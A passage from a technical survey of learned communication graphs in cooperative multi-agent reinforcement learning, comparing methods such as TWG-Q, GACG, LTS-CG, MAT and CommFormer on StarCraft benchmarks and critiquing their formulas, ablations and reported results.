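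The experiments do test the module that processes past time steps separately. On the two maps with slow weapons, Liu, Dou and colleagues computed the weights with a GRU (a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step) or self-attention instead of temporal convolution. Convolution did best, followed by the GRU and then self-attention. They argue that a GRU's memory mixes in the whole episode, while cooperation usually happens within a shorter period.

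They also varied the receptive field from 4 to 32 steps. An intermediate size, 8 or 16, worked best on each map, but the paper is inconsistent about which size suited which map. One sentence gives 16 as the best size on the Hellion map and 8 on the Ghost map. The explanation that follows reverses the two, on the grounds that Hellions reload faster and so need a smaller field. If the explanation is right, the best field is a little under three reload periods on both maps (8/3 and 16/6). If the first sentence is right, reload time does not explain the result. Either way, the best size depends on the task and has to be set before training.

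### What the weights showed on MMM2

Liu, Dou and colleagues drew the learned weights at four moments of one MMM2 battle, omitting weights below 0.3. At step 4, the strongest link joined the medic and the second Marauder. The medic was flying in front to draw enemy fire, then retreated towards that Marauder and began to heal the others. At steps 22 and 35, the first Marauder and the marines had moved forward to do as much damage as possible, and the first Marauder and two marines were killed as a result. By step 61, the second Marauder was leading the surviving marines and had strong links to them. Over the battle, the medic and the second Marauder had the most strong links, and a unit that needed healing usually had a strong link to the medic.

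This fits what one would want from a cooperation graph, but it describes a single battle, and the researchers interpreted the weights after watching it. A test would be to see whether cutting the strong links in a trained team makes it lose more often than cutting weak ones does.

The weights also do not reduce bandwidth use. TWG-Q's graph stays complete, so every agent still sends its messages and the weights only rank them, as with TarMAC's soft attention. TWG-Q could send fewer messages more easily than most methods, because an agent computes its weights from its own history and could request features only from the teammates it is about to weight heavily. Liu, Dou and colleagues did not try this.

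### Groups that share their links

*Group-Aware Coordination Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Lu and Xuan, 2024) introduced GACG, which uses an attention network to compute a number $\mu_{ij}$ for each pair of agents from their current observations. A second network groups the agents by their observations over the last $k$ steps, assuming that agents with similar observations will behave similarly. GACG then samples all link weights jointly from a Gaussian distribution whose means are the $\mu_{ij}$ and whose covariance comes from the groups. Two layers of graph convolution and QMIX's mixing network follow.

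Duan and colleagues want links within the same group to rise and fall together, and links in different groups to vary independently. Their formula does something simpler. Let $m$ be the list of all pairs, with a 1 for pairs in the same group and a 0 for the others. The covariance matrix is $m\,m^{\top}$, and drawing from a Gaussian with that covariance amounts to

$$c_{ij} = \mu_{ij} + z\, m_{ij}, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

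with a single random number $z$ for the whole team. If eight agents form two groups of four, $z$ shifts the 32 entries inside either group by the same amount, while the 32 entries between the groups keep their means exactly. As printed, the links of one group are therefore perfectly tied to those of the other, against the stated intention. At each step, chance decides how much the agents listen to their own group compared with the other.

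Duan and colleagues classify GACG's graph as sparse, but they describe no step that removes links, and a draw from a Gaussian is practically never exactly 0. By their formulas, GACG weights a complete graph, as TWG-Q does.

The training objective also includes a term meant to make agents in the same group act alike and agents in different groups act differently. The printed formula divides the average distance between groups by the average distance within them. Training minimises this term, so the printed formula would push groups closer together and agents within each group further apart, which is the opposite of the aim. The fraction is probably printed upside down, because the experiments with the term improved on those without it.

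The experiments use six SMAC maps, each with at least eight agents, and five seeds. GACG learned about as well as the other methods on the two easiest maps and better on the rest, where the weakest method varied. Four ablations, each on two maps, are more informative. Drawing the links from the group-based Gaussian worked better than using the attention weights directly, drawing each link independently from its own Gaussian, or drawing 0 or 1 for each link. Drawing 0 or 1 did worse than plain attention on the map with ten marines against eleven, so randomness alone did not help there. With eight agents, two groups worked best, followed by four, and both beat using no groups or giving each agent its own group. The best window for forming groups was 10 steps, and with 20 steps performance fell almost to the level of a single step. A window of intermediate length also worked best in TWG-Q.

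The covariance matrix has a row and a column for every pair of agents, so it has 10,000 entries for ten agents and about 531,000 for 27. On the map with ten marines, a million training steps took 7.8 hours, compared with 6.8 hours for QMIX.

### Links drawn from whole trajectories

The same three researchers' other method of that year, LTS-CG, removes links outright (Duan, Lu and Xuan, 2024, *Inferring Latent Temporal Sparse Coordination Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). It uses history to determine which links exist and current observations to set their weights.

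A convolution over time condenses each agent's sequence of observations into one vector. For every pair, a small network reads both vectors and produces a probability $\theta_{ij}$ that the link exists. The Gumbel trick then samples the link:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left( \frac{1}{s}\Big( \log\frac{\theta_{ij}}{1-\theta_{ij}} + g^1_{ij} - g^2_{ij} \Big) \right)$$

Here $g^1_{ij}$ and $g^2_{ij}$ are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, and the temperature $s$ controls how close the result comes to 0 or 1. With $\theta_{ij} = 0.8$, the logarithm is about 1.39. If the noise adds −0.5 to it, the link gets a value of 0.71 at $s = 1$ and practically 1 at $s = 0.1$. In one draw out of five, the noise outweighs the logarithm, and the link is then close to 0. At every time step, attention over the current observations gives each link a weight. Graph convolution and QMIX's mixing network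 work as in GACG.

LTS-CG adds two training signals for the graph. The first trains a network to predict each agent's next observation from the current ones, passing information along the sampled links. The network uses chains of up to three links and learns a coefficient for each length, whereas CDC's heat kernel fixes these coefficients in advance. The second trains the average of all the agents' features after the graph convolution to match the true state of the environment, which is available in training. Both signals reward a graph that carries useful information, but nothing in the objective rewards having fewer links, so the graph's sparsity is a by-product of training.

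On six SMAC maps, LTS-CG learned faster than the baselines early on and ended with competitive or better results. In an ablation on two maps that tested sparsity more directly, sampling links from the pair matrix worked better than using the same matrix as weights on a complete graph. Duan and colleagues think that irrelevant messages distracted the agents in the complete graph. Sampling may instead have helped exploration by adding noise, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. In a second ablation on the same maps, without the extra training signals, links chosen from trajectories worked better than links chosen from a single observation.

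The most discouraging result for learned graphs came on the two largest maps, with 25 marines a side and with 27 against 30, where QMIX beat both DICG and DCG without any messages. LTS-CG did well on both maps. DCG scores every pair of actions for every pair of agents, which is also very slow, as these figures for 25 marines show. CASEC and SOP-CG also score pairs of actions, but they try to drop some links.

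| Method | Hours per million training steps | Graphics memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| DICG | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| LTS-CG | 10.4 | 11.9 |
| DCG | 18.8 | 13.4 |
| SOP-CG | more than 7 days | 25.4 |
| CASEC | did not run | over 48 |

Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues classify LTS-CG and GACG, like GA-Comm and MAGIC, as methods that need a central coordinator while the team acts. The sparse graph of LTS-CG therefore does not reduce message traffic either.

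### A rerun by another team

*TIGER-MARL* (Gupta, Twardecka and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called TIGER and provided an outside test of GraphMIX, DICG, GACG and LTS-CG, rerunning them on two tasks with five trials each. In Gather, agents have at most eight steps to assemble at one of three goals. One goal, which only nearby agents can identify, is worth 10 points if all agents reach it, another goal is worth 5, and the team loses 5 if only some arrive. In Tag, agents chase faster evaders in a particle world.

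Their results for Gather contradict those of Duan and colleagues, who had found that LTS-CG beat DICG there. In the rerun, DICG did much better than both LTS-CG and GACG. Each team was presenting its own method and may have tuned the competing methods less carefully. Because LTS-CG's advantage over DICG reversed in the rerun, it is weak evidence for sampling links from history, at least on this task.

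TIGER instead puts the past into the graph. It scores all links with attention, keeps the highest-scoring half, and then links each agent to its own state one step earlier and to the earlier states of its current neighbours. A further attention layer combines all of these. DICG with TIGER had a modestly higher final win rate on Gather than DICG alone and reached it much earlier, and the gain on Tag was larger. On Gather, removing the neighbours' earlier states clearly reduced performance. Keeping only 10% of the links also hurt, and keeping 90% was no better than keeping half. Going back two steps instead of one hardly helped, perhaps because the episodes are short. In Tag, where an episode lasts up to 100 steps, longer histories tended to help, though the differences were small.

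## Transformers with a learned set of links, 2022–2025

Attention in a transformer amounts to a weighted communication graph when the sequence consists of agents instead of words. Every agent puts a learned weight on every other agent, much as in TarMAC or DICG. From 2022, researchers used whole transformers to control cooperative teams, and soon afterwards they developed methods that learn which of the transformer's links a team can do without.

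### One agent after another

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem* (Wen, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT). MAT reads the agents' observations and generates their actions one agent at a time, much as a translation model reads a sentence and writes it in another language word by word. Its encoder applies attention to all the observations at once and produces one vector per agent. Its decoder then chooses the agents' actions in order, using the actions already chosen as inputs. A mask keeps each agent from attending to the actions of later agents.

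The justification is a theorem about advantages. An action's advantage is the amount by which it raises the team's expected reward. Let $Q(o, a_1, \dots, a_m)$ be the expected reward when the first $m$ agents take the given actions and the rest follow their current policies. The advantage of a joint action is then

$$A(o, a_1, \dots, a_n) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} \Big[ Q(o, a_1, \dots, a_m) - Q(o, a_1, \dots, a_{m-1}) \Big]$$

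Each bracket is one agent's advantage given the choices before it. Neighbouring terms cancel, so the equation holds for any order of the agents.

Suppose two predators are beside one prey. The team earns 10 if both attack, loses 2 if only one does, and earns 0 if neither does. If each predator attacks one time in ten, the average reward is −0.26. When predator 1 attacks, the average falls to −0.8 because predator 2 rarely joins in, so predator 1's advantage is −0.54. If predator 2 also attacks, the reward rises from −0.8 to 10, so its advantage is 10.8. The two advantages add up to 10.26, which is the joint advantage, 10 − (−0.26).

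When both predators choose at the same time, that negative advantage leads to the relative overgeneralisation that DICG's predator-prey game tested. In MAT, predator 2 receives predator 1's choice before making its own, so it can learn to join whenever predator 1 attacks. Once predator 2 has learned this, attacking is worth close to 10 for predator 1 as well. Choosing in sequence also shortens the search. With ten predators, MAT compares five moves at each of ten steps instead of 9.8 million joint moves.

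Wen and colleagues argue that training in this way improves the team steadily, because if every agent in the chain makes a change with a positive advantage, the sum is positive too. An earlier algorithm, HAPPO, used this fact by updating the agents' policies one at a time. MAT can update them all at once, because during training the decoder reads the recorded actions of earlier agents and doesn't have to wait for them.

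The guarantee is weaker in practice because it assumes exact advantages and strictly limited policy changes. MAT estimates advantages from samples and limits changes with PPO's clipping rule, so an update can still make the team worse. The loss also multiplies every agent's update by the same estimate of the joint advantage, instead of using the separate advantages in the theorem. Even an exact guarantee would only lead to a state in which no agent gains by changing its policy alone, and two predators that never attack are already in such a state.

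On 15 SMAC maps, MAT won between 90.6% and 100% of games. Every agent's action depends on all the observations and on the earlier agents' actions, so MAT needs centralised execution, although it is often called a CTDE method, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. Wen and colleagues also built MAT-Dec, a variant that fits CTDE. It keeps the encoder as a critic for training and gives each agent a policy that uses only its own observation. MAT-Dec did not beat MAT on any map, and its largest deficit was 13 points, on the map with 25 marines a side.

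### A matrix of links inside the attention

MAT's encoder is a fully connected graph. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication from Graph Modeling Perspective* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CommFormer, which keeps MAT's encoder and decoder but removes most of the links. It learns a matrix $\alpha$ with one number for each ordered pair of the $N$ agents and keeps the links with the highest numbers. The designer sets the share $\mathcal{S}$ of the $N^2$ entries to keep. The graph is static, unlike those of CDC and TWG-Q.

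The links affect attention in two ways. With $h_i$ as agent $i$'s encoded observation, the score that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$'s message is

$$s_{ij} = \begin{cases} (h_i + r_{i \to j})\, W_q^{\top} W_k\, (h_j + r_{j \to i}) & \text{if } j \text{ sends to } i \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second line is a mask. Attention takes the exponential of each score, and $e^{-\infty}$ is 0, so a sender without a link gets no attention weight. This avoids the problem in GA-Comm, where dropped agents still diluted the useful messages. An embedding layer turns the adjacency matrix into the vectors $r_{i \to j}$ and $r_{j \to i}$, which give the network explicit information about the link in each direction. These vectors may add little if the layer reads the final 0s and 1s, because $r_{j \to i}$ is then the same for every message that gets past the mask, and $r_{i \to j}$ shows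 only whether the link also runs the other way.

The decoder applies the same mask on top of MAT's ordering, so agent $i$ can attend to agent $j$'s action only if $j$ comes earlier and sends to $i$. Hu and colleagues write that CommFormer keeps MAT's guarantee of steady improvement. However, the theorem behind that guarantee assumes that each agent knows all the earlier agents' actions, and the mask hides some of them. The argument would need an extra step to cover a sparse graph, and the paper doesn't supply one.

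### Training the links and the network together

Choosing the best links requires knowing how well a network would do with each set of links after full training. Hu and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem on two levels. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights of the encoder and decoder, the problem is

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(\alpha), \alpha\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta, \alpha), \quad |\alpha| \le \mathcal{S} N^2$$

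Here $|\alpha|$ is the number of links. The inner problem finds the best weights for a given graph, and the outer problem finds the graph whose best weights have the lowest loss on separate games. Solving the inner problem for every candidate graph would take far too long, so CommFormer alternates between one gradient step on the weights and one on the links:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \xi\, \nabla_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta, \alpha), \qquad \alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \eta\, \nabla_{\alpha} \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(\theta, \alpha)$$

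The step sizes are $\xi$ and $\eta$. The shortcut evaluates each link using the current weights, which were tuned to the links the network has been using, so a link that would become valuable after more training can look useless at first. The paper's pseudocode uses a single batch for both steps, although the text describes separate games for training and validation.

Random sampling reduces the risk of settling on a graph too early. During training, CommFormer applies the Gumbel trick to row $i$ of the matrix, adding noise $g_j$ and keeping the $k = \mathcal{S}N$ highest values:

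$$e_i = \text{top-}k\big[\mathrm{softmax}(\alpha_{i1} + g_1, \dots, \alpha_{iN} + g_N)\big]$$

The result $e_i$ is a row of 0s and 1s. At test time CommFormer leaves out the noise and keeps the $k$ largest entries of the row.

### One row for five agents

With five agents and $\mathcal{S} = 0.4$, each row keeps two links, so the matrix keeps 10 of its 25 entries. Suppose agent 1's row is as follows, with one random draw of noise.

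| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned entry | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | −0.4 |
| Noise | 0.1 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Softmax of the sum | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Link in this draw | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Link at test time | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With these entries, only about 36% of the noisy draws select agents 2 and 4, so the network regularly trains with other links. As training moves the entries further apart, the draws vary less. Hu and colleagues show a run on a SMAC map in which the graph changed a great deal early on, but only one or two links changed at a time by the end.

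Agent 1's own entry competes with the others because the formula doesn't exclude the diagonal. If an agent selects itself, it has one fewer link for its teammates. If it doesn't, its own observation still reaches the next layer through a connection that bypasses attention. The 10 entries could therefore include zero to five self-links, so the team would use between 25% and 50% of the 20 possible links between different agents. The usual statement that CommFormer keeps 40% of the links includes self-links in the count.

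The paper doesn't explain how it rounds $k$ either. $\mathcal{S}N$ is 3.2 with eight agents and 1.2 with three. On the map where two Colossi fight 64 Zerglings it is 0.8, so rounding down would leave the Colossi with no links, and rounding up would give each of them one link, possibly to itself.

It is also unclear whether the row lists the agents that agent 1 sends to or those it hears from. According to the text, each agent sends to a fixed number of others, which fits the motivation, since a radio can serve only a limited number of receivers at once. In that case agent 1 sends to agents 2 and 4, and the number of messages it receives depends on the other rows. In the later version with gates, however, agent $i$'s decision whether to *receive* multiplies row $i$, which makes sense only if the row lists the agents it hears from. On that reading, every agent receives two messages, but one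 agent may have to send to the whole team.

### Results with 40% of the links

Hu and colleagues tested CommFormer on 14 SMAC maps with $\mathcal{S} = 0.4$, training for 0.5 to 20 million steps depending on the map. They also trained a version with all links. Both versions reached 100% on ten maps. The table shows the four maps where they differed and four others that help judge the baselines. The "rerun" column gives Hu and colleagues' figures for MAT, and the next two columns give Wen and colleagues' original figures for MAT and MAT-Dec.

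| Map | CommFormer, 40% | CommFormer, all links | MAT, rerun | MAT, original | MAT-Dec, original | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 89.6 | 93.8 | 81.3 | 90.6 | 83.1 | 88.2 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 96.9 | 100 | 80.2 | 100 | 95.3 | 93.1 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 96.9 | 100 | 93.8 | 98.8 | 93.8 | 88.4 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 87.5 | 100 | 79.2 | 96.5 | 85.3 | 84.3 |
| MMM2 | 100 | 100 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 91.2 | 81.8 |
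| MMM | 100 | 100 | 83.3 | 100 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| 3s5z | 100 | 100 | 74.0 | 100 | 100 | 72.5 |
| 25m | 100 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 | 86.9 | 100 |

The largest loss from removing links came on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where three Stalkers and five Zealots face an army with one more Zealot. After 20 million steps, the sparse version won 87.5% of games and the full version won all of them. The gap of 4.2 points on 5m_vs_6m may be noise. Hu and colleagues do not report the number of runs, but all of CommFormer's win rates are multiples of 1/96, as three runs of 32 test games would give. On that assumption, the gap is four games on 5m_vs_6m and twelve on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Some entries combine an average of 100.0 with a spread of 3.1, which is impossible if both describe the same games, so small differences mean little.

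Hu and colleagues conclude that CommFormer significantly outperforms the state of the art, but their comparison with MAT doesn't support this. According to their appendix, the MAT baseline has a fully decentralised actor for each agent, which makes it MAT-Dec. Their rerun also did worse than the original MAT-Dec on several maps, most strikingly on 25m, where it scored 0.0% instead of 86.9%. Their figures for MAPPO, HAPPO, QMIX and UPDeT (a transformer that each agent applies to its own observation) are identical to those published by Wen and colleagues, including the spreads. The same published table includes results for the full MAT, and compared with those, CommFormer at 40% is ahead on one map, behind on four and level on nine.

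This is still a respectable result, because the full MAT uses every link. It means a team on these maps can lose more than half its links and play almost as well. However, MAPPO's agents win at least 93% of games on nine of the 14 maps without sending any messages, so most of these battles hardly test communication.

CommFormer's actors may not have worked as the paper describes, and nothing in the paper settles the question. Hu and colleagues published instructions with their code for running a variant called "commformer_dec". If the suffix means the same as in MAT-Dec, each agent chose its action without knowing earlier agents' choices, and the reported results may have nothing to do with the chain of decisions.

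### Maps with poor sight, football and the hunt

The evidence that communication helps is stronger on maps that other researchers designed to require it. On 1o2r_vs_4r, a scouting Overseer and two Roaches face four Reapers, and the team must share information to find the enemy. After 20 million steps, CommFormer won 96.9% of games, while QMIX, which sends no messages, won 51.1%. On 1o10b_vs_1r, where the units also see little, the figures were 96.9% and 51.4%. On 5z_vs_1ul, which demands close coordination, CommFormer won every game and QMIX won 82.6%.

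These gaps are too large to be noise, but they show the value of messages rather than of a learned graph. QGNN, which combines agents' values with a graph network, won 93.8% on 1o2r_vs_4r and 98.0% on 1o10b_vs_1r, slightly more than CommFormer on the latter. TarMAC won only about 40% on the two maps with poor sight, and MAGIC won 22.3% and 5.8%, so a communication channel alone is not enough. Hu and colleagues report no version with all links on these maps, where removing links should do the most damage.

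In the football scenario with three attackers, CommFormer scored in every episode and MAGIC in 98.2% of them. CommFormer took 25.4 steps on average, and MAGIC took 34.3. Since each player already sees the whole pitch, the faster scoring must come from better coordination or a better network.

In the hunt with three predators, CommFormer took 4.99 steps on average, compared with 8.30 for HetNet, the best baseline, and 10.6 for MAGIC. If the board was the usual five-by-five one, three predators that knew the prey's position from the start would need about 4.6 steps on average for the last one to arrive. CommFormer's predators see only the squares next to them, so an average of 4.99 steps leaves almost no time to search. Either they search very well or the studies count steps differently. In a harder hunt, where one agent has no sensors and must capture the prey that two others find, CommFormer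 took 7.61 steps and HetNet took 9.98.

### Random graphs and fewer links

Hu and colleagues tested the learned links by drawing ten random graphs for each of several SMAC maps, keeping each graph fixed and training the rest of the network as usual. The results varied widely from graph to graph, while CommFormer reached the top level on each map shown. This is a fairer test of the links than a comparison with MAGIC or TarMAC, because only the links change. It supports the modest claim that learning the links is safer than picking one random graph. Hu and colleagues show learning curves rather than numbers, so it is harder to judge how far the learned graph beats the best of the ten random ones.

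Hu and colleagues also varied the share of links. On 1c3s5z, a map with nine agents, a team won every game even when each agent had a single link. Larger teams and harder maps needed more links, and performance rose with the share, so they treat the fully connected version as an upper bound. This agrees with Pynadath and Tambe's theorem that free messages never hurt an optimal team, but differs from the football experiment with MAGIC, where the sparser graph did better than the full one. In CommFormer, removing links saves messages but does not appear to make learning easier.

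CommFormer's saving in messages is more real than that of GA-Comm, MAGIC or LTS-CG, which need a central coordinator. Its agents know their links before the game begins, and a pair without a link never needs a channel. With 27 agents, 11 links each and no self-links, the agents send 297 observation messages per step instead of 702. Hu and colleagues suggest a warehouse where robots communicate over fixed wires as one application. For robots in the open, they propose forming groups by distance and searching for a graph within each group.

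### The price of a chain and a fixed matrix

The decoder has agents choose actions in sequence, which reduces search but makes later agents wait. In a team of 27, the last agent acts only after the other 26 have chosen, and each choice has to reach the agents that use it. MAT's attention also needs time and memory that grow with the square of the number of agents, according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024). CommFormer's mask could shorten the wait by letting agents with no path of links between them choose at the same time, but the published procedure still runs the decoder once per agent.

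Designers also have to choose how to order the agents in the chain. Earlier agents influence later ones but not the reverse, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Wen and colleagues shuffle the order at every training iteration. *AOAD-MAT* (2025) modifies MAT to learn the order instead. It fixes which agent acts first, and the network then predicts which agent should act next.

CommFormer's matrix works for only one team size, since a matrix for ten agents has no row or column for an eleventh. When Hu and colleagues write that the method works regardless of the number of agents, they mean that it can learn a new matrix for each map. MAT has no such matrix and accepts teams of any size. Wen and colleagues trained it on eight maps and then tested it on another with a larger team, 27m_vs_30m. It won no games at first, but after training on 10% of the usual number of examples it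 won 71.2%, compared with 26.8% for a MAPPO network that went through the same procedure and 0.3% for a MAT that started from scratch.

A static matrix also indexes agents by number. On 25m the marines are identical, so a permanent link from marine 3 to marine 17 can reflect little more than where the two start and their places in the chain. If marine 17 dies, the link is useless for the rest of the battle.

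A rule can replace the matrix when team sizes vary. *Exponential Topology-enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces ExpoComm, which arranges the agents in a ring and links each one to those 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places away. The number of links per agent grows only with the logarithm of the team size, and a message crosses a team of eight in at most three hops. The paper's tests on large teams use CommFormer as the baseline with learned links. *Cayley Graph Optimization for Scalable Multi-Agent Communication Topologies* (Luo and Shao, 2026) keeps the ring but uses reinforcement learning to search for better distances than powers of two. The search minimises the number of hops between the two most distant agents and ignores the team's task, so it cannot learn which agents have useful information to send.

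### Gates that decide when to listen

CommFormer's links carry messages at every step, whether or not the agents need them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Learning in Multi-Agent Systems from Graph Modeling Perspective*, gave each agent a gate, a small network that takes the agent's current observation and outputs 1 to listen or 0 to ignore all incoming messages. CommFormer first learns its links as before. The links then stay fixed while the gates and the rest of the network train by the same alternating steps.

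The gated version, CommFormer-dyn, matched the static one on most of the easier maps and did better on 5m_vs_6m (92.7% versus 89.6%), but it did worse on harder tasks.

| Task | Static links | With gates | Without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z, % won | 87.5 | 78.1 | 84.3 (MAPPO) |
| 6h_vs_8z, % won | 96.9 | 83.3 | 88.4 (MAPPO) |
| 1o2r_vs_4r, % won | 96.9 | 88.5 | 51.1 (QMIX) |
| 1o10b_vs_1r, % won | 96.9 | 84.4 | 51.4 (QMIX) |
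| Hunt with a blind capturer, steps | 7.61 | 15.7 | – |

On the first two maps, the gated team did worse than the MAPPO team, which did not communicate. On the two maps with poor sight, gating lost 8 to 13 points. The worst result was in the hunt with a blind capturer, which took twice as long. The capturer has no sensors, so its gate has almost no information to base a decision on, which may explain the failure.

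Hu and colleagues also tried giving the gates a memory of earlier steps, but the win rate fell from 92.7% to 66.7% on 5m_vs_6m, from 100% to 75.0% on 25m and from 92.7% to about 44% on MMM2. They suggest that old information misleads the gate. However, TWG-Q's weights also came from history and worked well, so a recurrent gate may instead be harder to train in this set-up.

Hu and colleagues plot one battle on 5m_vs_6m to show what the gates save. Marines 4 and 5 never listened, marine 3 always did, and marines 1 and 2 switched back and forth. Permanently removing the links to marines 4 and 5 would have saved the same messages without gates, so only the gates of marines 1 and 2 did anything a static graph could not. The paper compares the 92.7% win rate with 81.3% for a team without communication, but the 81.3% is from the rerun of MAT, and MAPPO won 88.2% on the same map without messages.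 The receiver decides whether to listen, so the sender saves a transmission only if the receiver can tell it in time not to send.

### A new directed graph at every step

TGCNet (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024, *Bridging Training and Execution via Dynamic Directed Graph-Based Communication*) recomputes the links themselves at every time step. Each step starts with a full exchange, in which every agent receives the others' encoded histories. Several small gating units, called keys, then each use the Gumbel trick to output yes or no for every link, and a link exists if at least one key outputs yes. More keys therefore make a denser graph. If each key output yes 30% of the time, independently of the others, one key would keep 30% of the links and three keys about 66%. A transformer combines the messages sent over these links with the agent's own history and estimates the value of each action.

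TGCNet also uses the graph in training. It replaces the true state, which QMIX's mixing network takes as input, with a summary. It computes this summary by running three rounds of graph convolution over the learned links and pooling the results into one vector. When Zhang and colleagues gave the mixing network the true state instead, the results on three SMAC maps were about the same, so the summary seems to lose little information that matters on those maps.

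With five seeds per method, TGCNet did best or tied for best in all their tests. It beat GraphMIX by about 20% on Hallway, where agents starting from different places must coordinate to reach a goal, and QMIX failed there. GraphMIX's result is puzzling because the original uses its graph only during training, so its agents should do no better in Hallway than QMIX's, unless Zhang and colleagues' version also passes messages. On the SMAC maps that don't depend on communication, IC3Net, DGN and G2ANet all did worse than QMIX, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to redundant messages.

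To test the learned graph, Zhang and colleagues replaced the keys with full communication. Both versions reached the same final performance on all three maps, although the full version learned more slowly on one of them. That suggests the keys do no harm, but the maps come from the group where messages matter little, so the test proves little. The keys also don't avoid the initial exchange, because choosing which messages to keep requires every agent's history. Zhang and colleagues describe TGCNet as the first use of dynamic directed graphs in MARL, but MAGIC, which isn't among their baselines, had already learned a new directed graph at every step in 2021.

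### Agents that act at different times

All the methods so far assume that the whole team acts and communicates in step. Satellites and underwater robots often can't, because power limits and slow links let them act only now and then. *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (Dolan, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) introduces AsynCoMARL for this case. Each agent gets a random interval at the start of an episode and then acts only once per interval. Two agents share a link only if they are within communication range and both are acting. Distance and timing therefore determine the links, and a graph transformer, which is attention restricted to linked nodes, learns to weight the messages. It takes the distance between nodes as an additional input. Obstacles and goals are nodes too, so the same mechanism handles everything an agent can sense.

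During training, agents that act at the same moment share a reward, which encourages them to cooperate when they can. Dolan and colleagues tested the method on satellites that must each reach a goal without colliding, using 2 million training steps, five seeds and 100 test episodes. The communication rate below is the number of messages divided by the largest number possible.

| Method | Measure | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents | 10 agents |
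|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsynCoMARL | Communication rate | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| | Success, % | 97 | 98 | 86 | 86 |
| | Collisions per agent | 0.45 | 0.85 | 2.16 | 6.38 |
| MAAC | Communication rate | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| | Success, % | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Collisions per agent | 0.30 | 1.20 | 2.52 | 4.20 |
| Asynchronous MAPPO | Communication rate | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
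| | Success, % | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Collisions per agent | 0.86 | 6.05 | 12.3 | 25.7 |

Dolan and colleagues report 26% fewer messages at similar success and collision rates. AsynCoMARL had the lowest message rate at every team size and reached its goals sooner than MAAC, but it failed more often in larger teams, and with ten agents it had about 50% more collisions than MAAC. MAAC's message count is hard to interpret because its agents send nothing while they act. AsynCoMARL's message rate depends on how often active satellites are near each other, because its agents never decide to stay silent.

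DGN didn't succeed in any episode. Dolan and colleagues attribute this to DGN weighting all neighbours equally, but DGN as published computes attention weights, so the cause probably lies elsewhere. Training time also matters. GCS, which generates a graph for coordinating the agents' actions, succeeded in 1% of episodes with ten agents after 2 million steps, but after 5 million it did as well as it had with smaller teams.

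An ablation with ten agents removed the graph transformer and capped the number of agents that could act at once. The transformer improved the success rate by 83% and collisions by 92% with at most two active agents, and by 69% and 40% with up to five. In a second environment, four blind rovers depend on messages from four towers that can see. AsynCoMARL succeeded in 50% of episodes and MAAC in 56%, but AsynCoMARL used one network for both kinds of agent while MAAC trained a separate one for each.

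## Whether the learned graph improves cooperation, 2020–2026

Nearly every method described so far won most of the comparisons in its own paper. A higher score alone doesn't show that the learned graph helped, since a new method usually changes the network, the training and the amount of tuning along with the graph. For a convincing case, a team with a learned graph has to beat both a well-trained team that sends no messages and a team whose sparse graph follows a simple rule. The scores also have to be comparable, the agents have to act on the messages they receive, and the gain has to remain when the channel has limited range or capacity.

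### How well silent teams play

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, trained SMAC teams with independent PPO (IPPO). Each agent's policy and critic use only that agent's observations, and the shared network weights are the only centralised element. After 10 million training steps, IPPO's median win rate was 90% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 60% on 6h_vs_8z and 80% on corridor, where six Zealots hold a narrow passage against 24 Zerglings. IPPO beat QMIX on all three maps, although QMIX uses the full game state during training.

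IPPO did substantially worse on several hard maps when its critic was given the full state. The extra information made learning harder, as it did for the DICG agents that communicated while acting. However, MAPPO, which like IPPO sends no messages between agents, does well on SMAC with a critic that uses global information.

*SMACv2* ran a more radical test. If a game always starts in the same position and its rules involve no chance, some fixed list of moves is as good as any strategy, so a team can play it without observations. To find out how close SMAC comes to this, *SMACv2* trained MAPPO and QMIX agents that received only their identity number and the current time step. The critic and the mixing network still had the full state during training.

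On four maps, including 3s5z and 1c3s5z, the clock-only MAPPO agents did as well as agents with normal observations. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m they did worse but still won often. Clock-only QMIX agents also did well on 2c_vs_64zg and on MMM2, which is central to the TWG-Q results. Only four SMAC maps were too hard for both clock-only algorithms: 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and corridor.

In another experiment, a network predicted the team values that a trained QMIX had learned. Every feature was hidden from the network, so its input was little more than the time step, yet its average error stayed below 12% of the mean value on every map except 5m_vs_6m.

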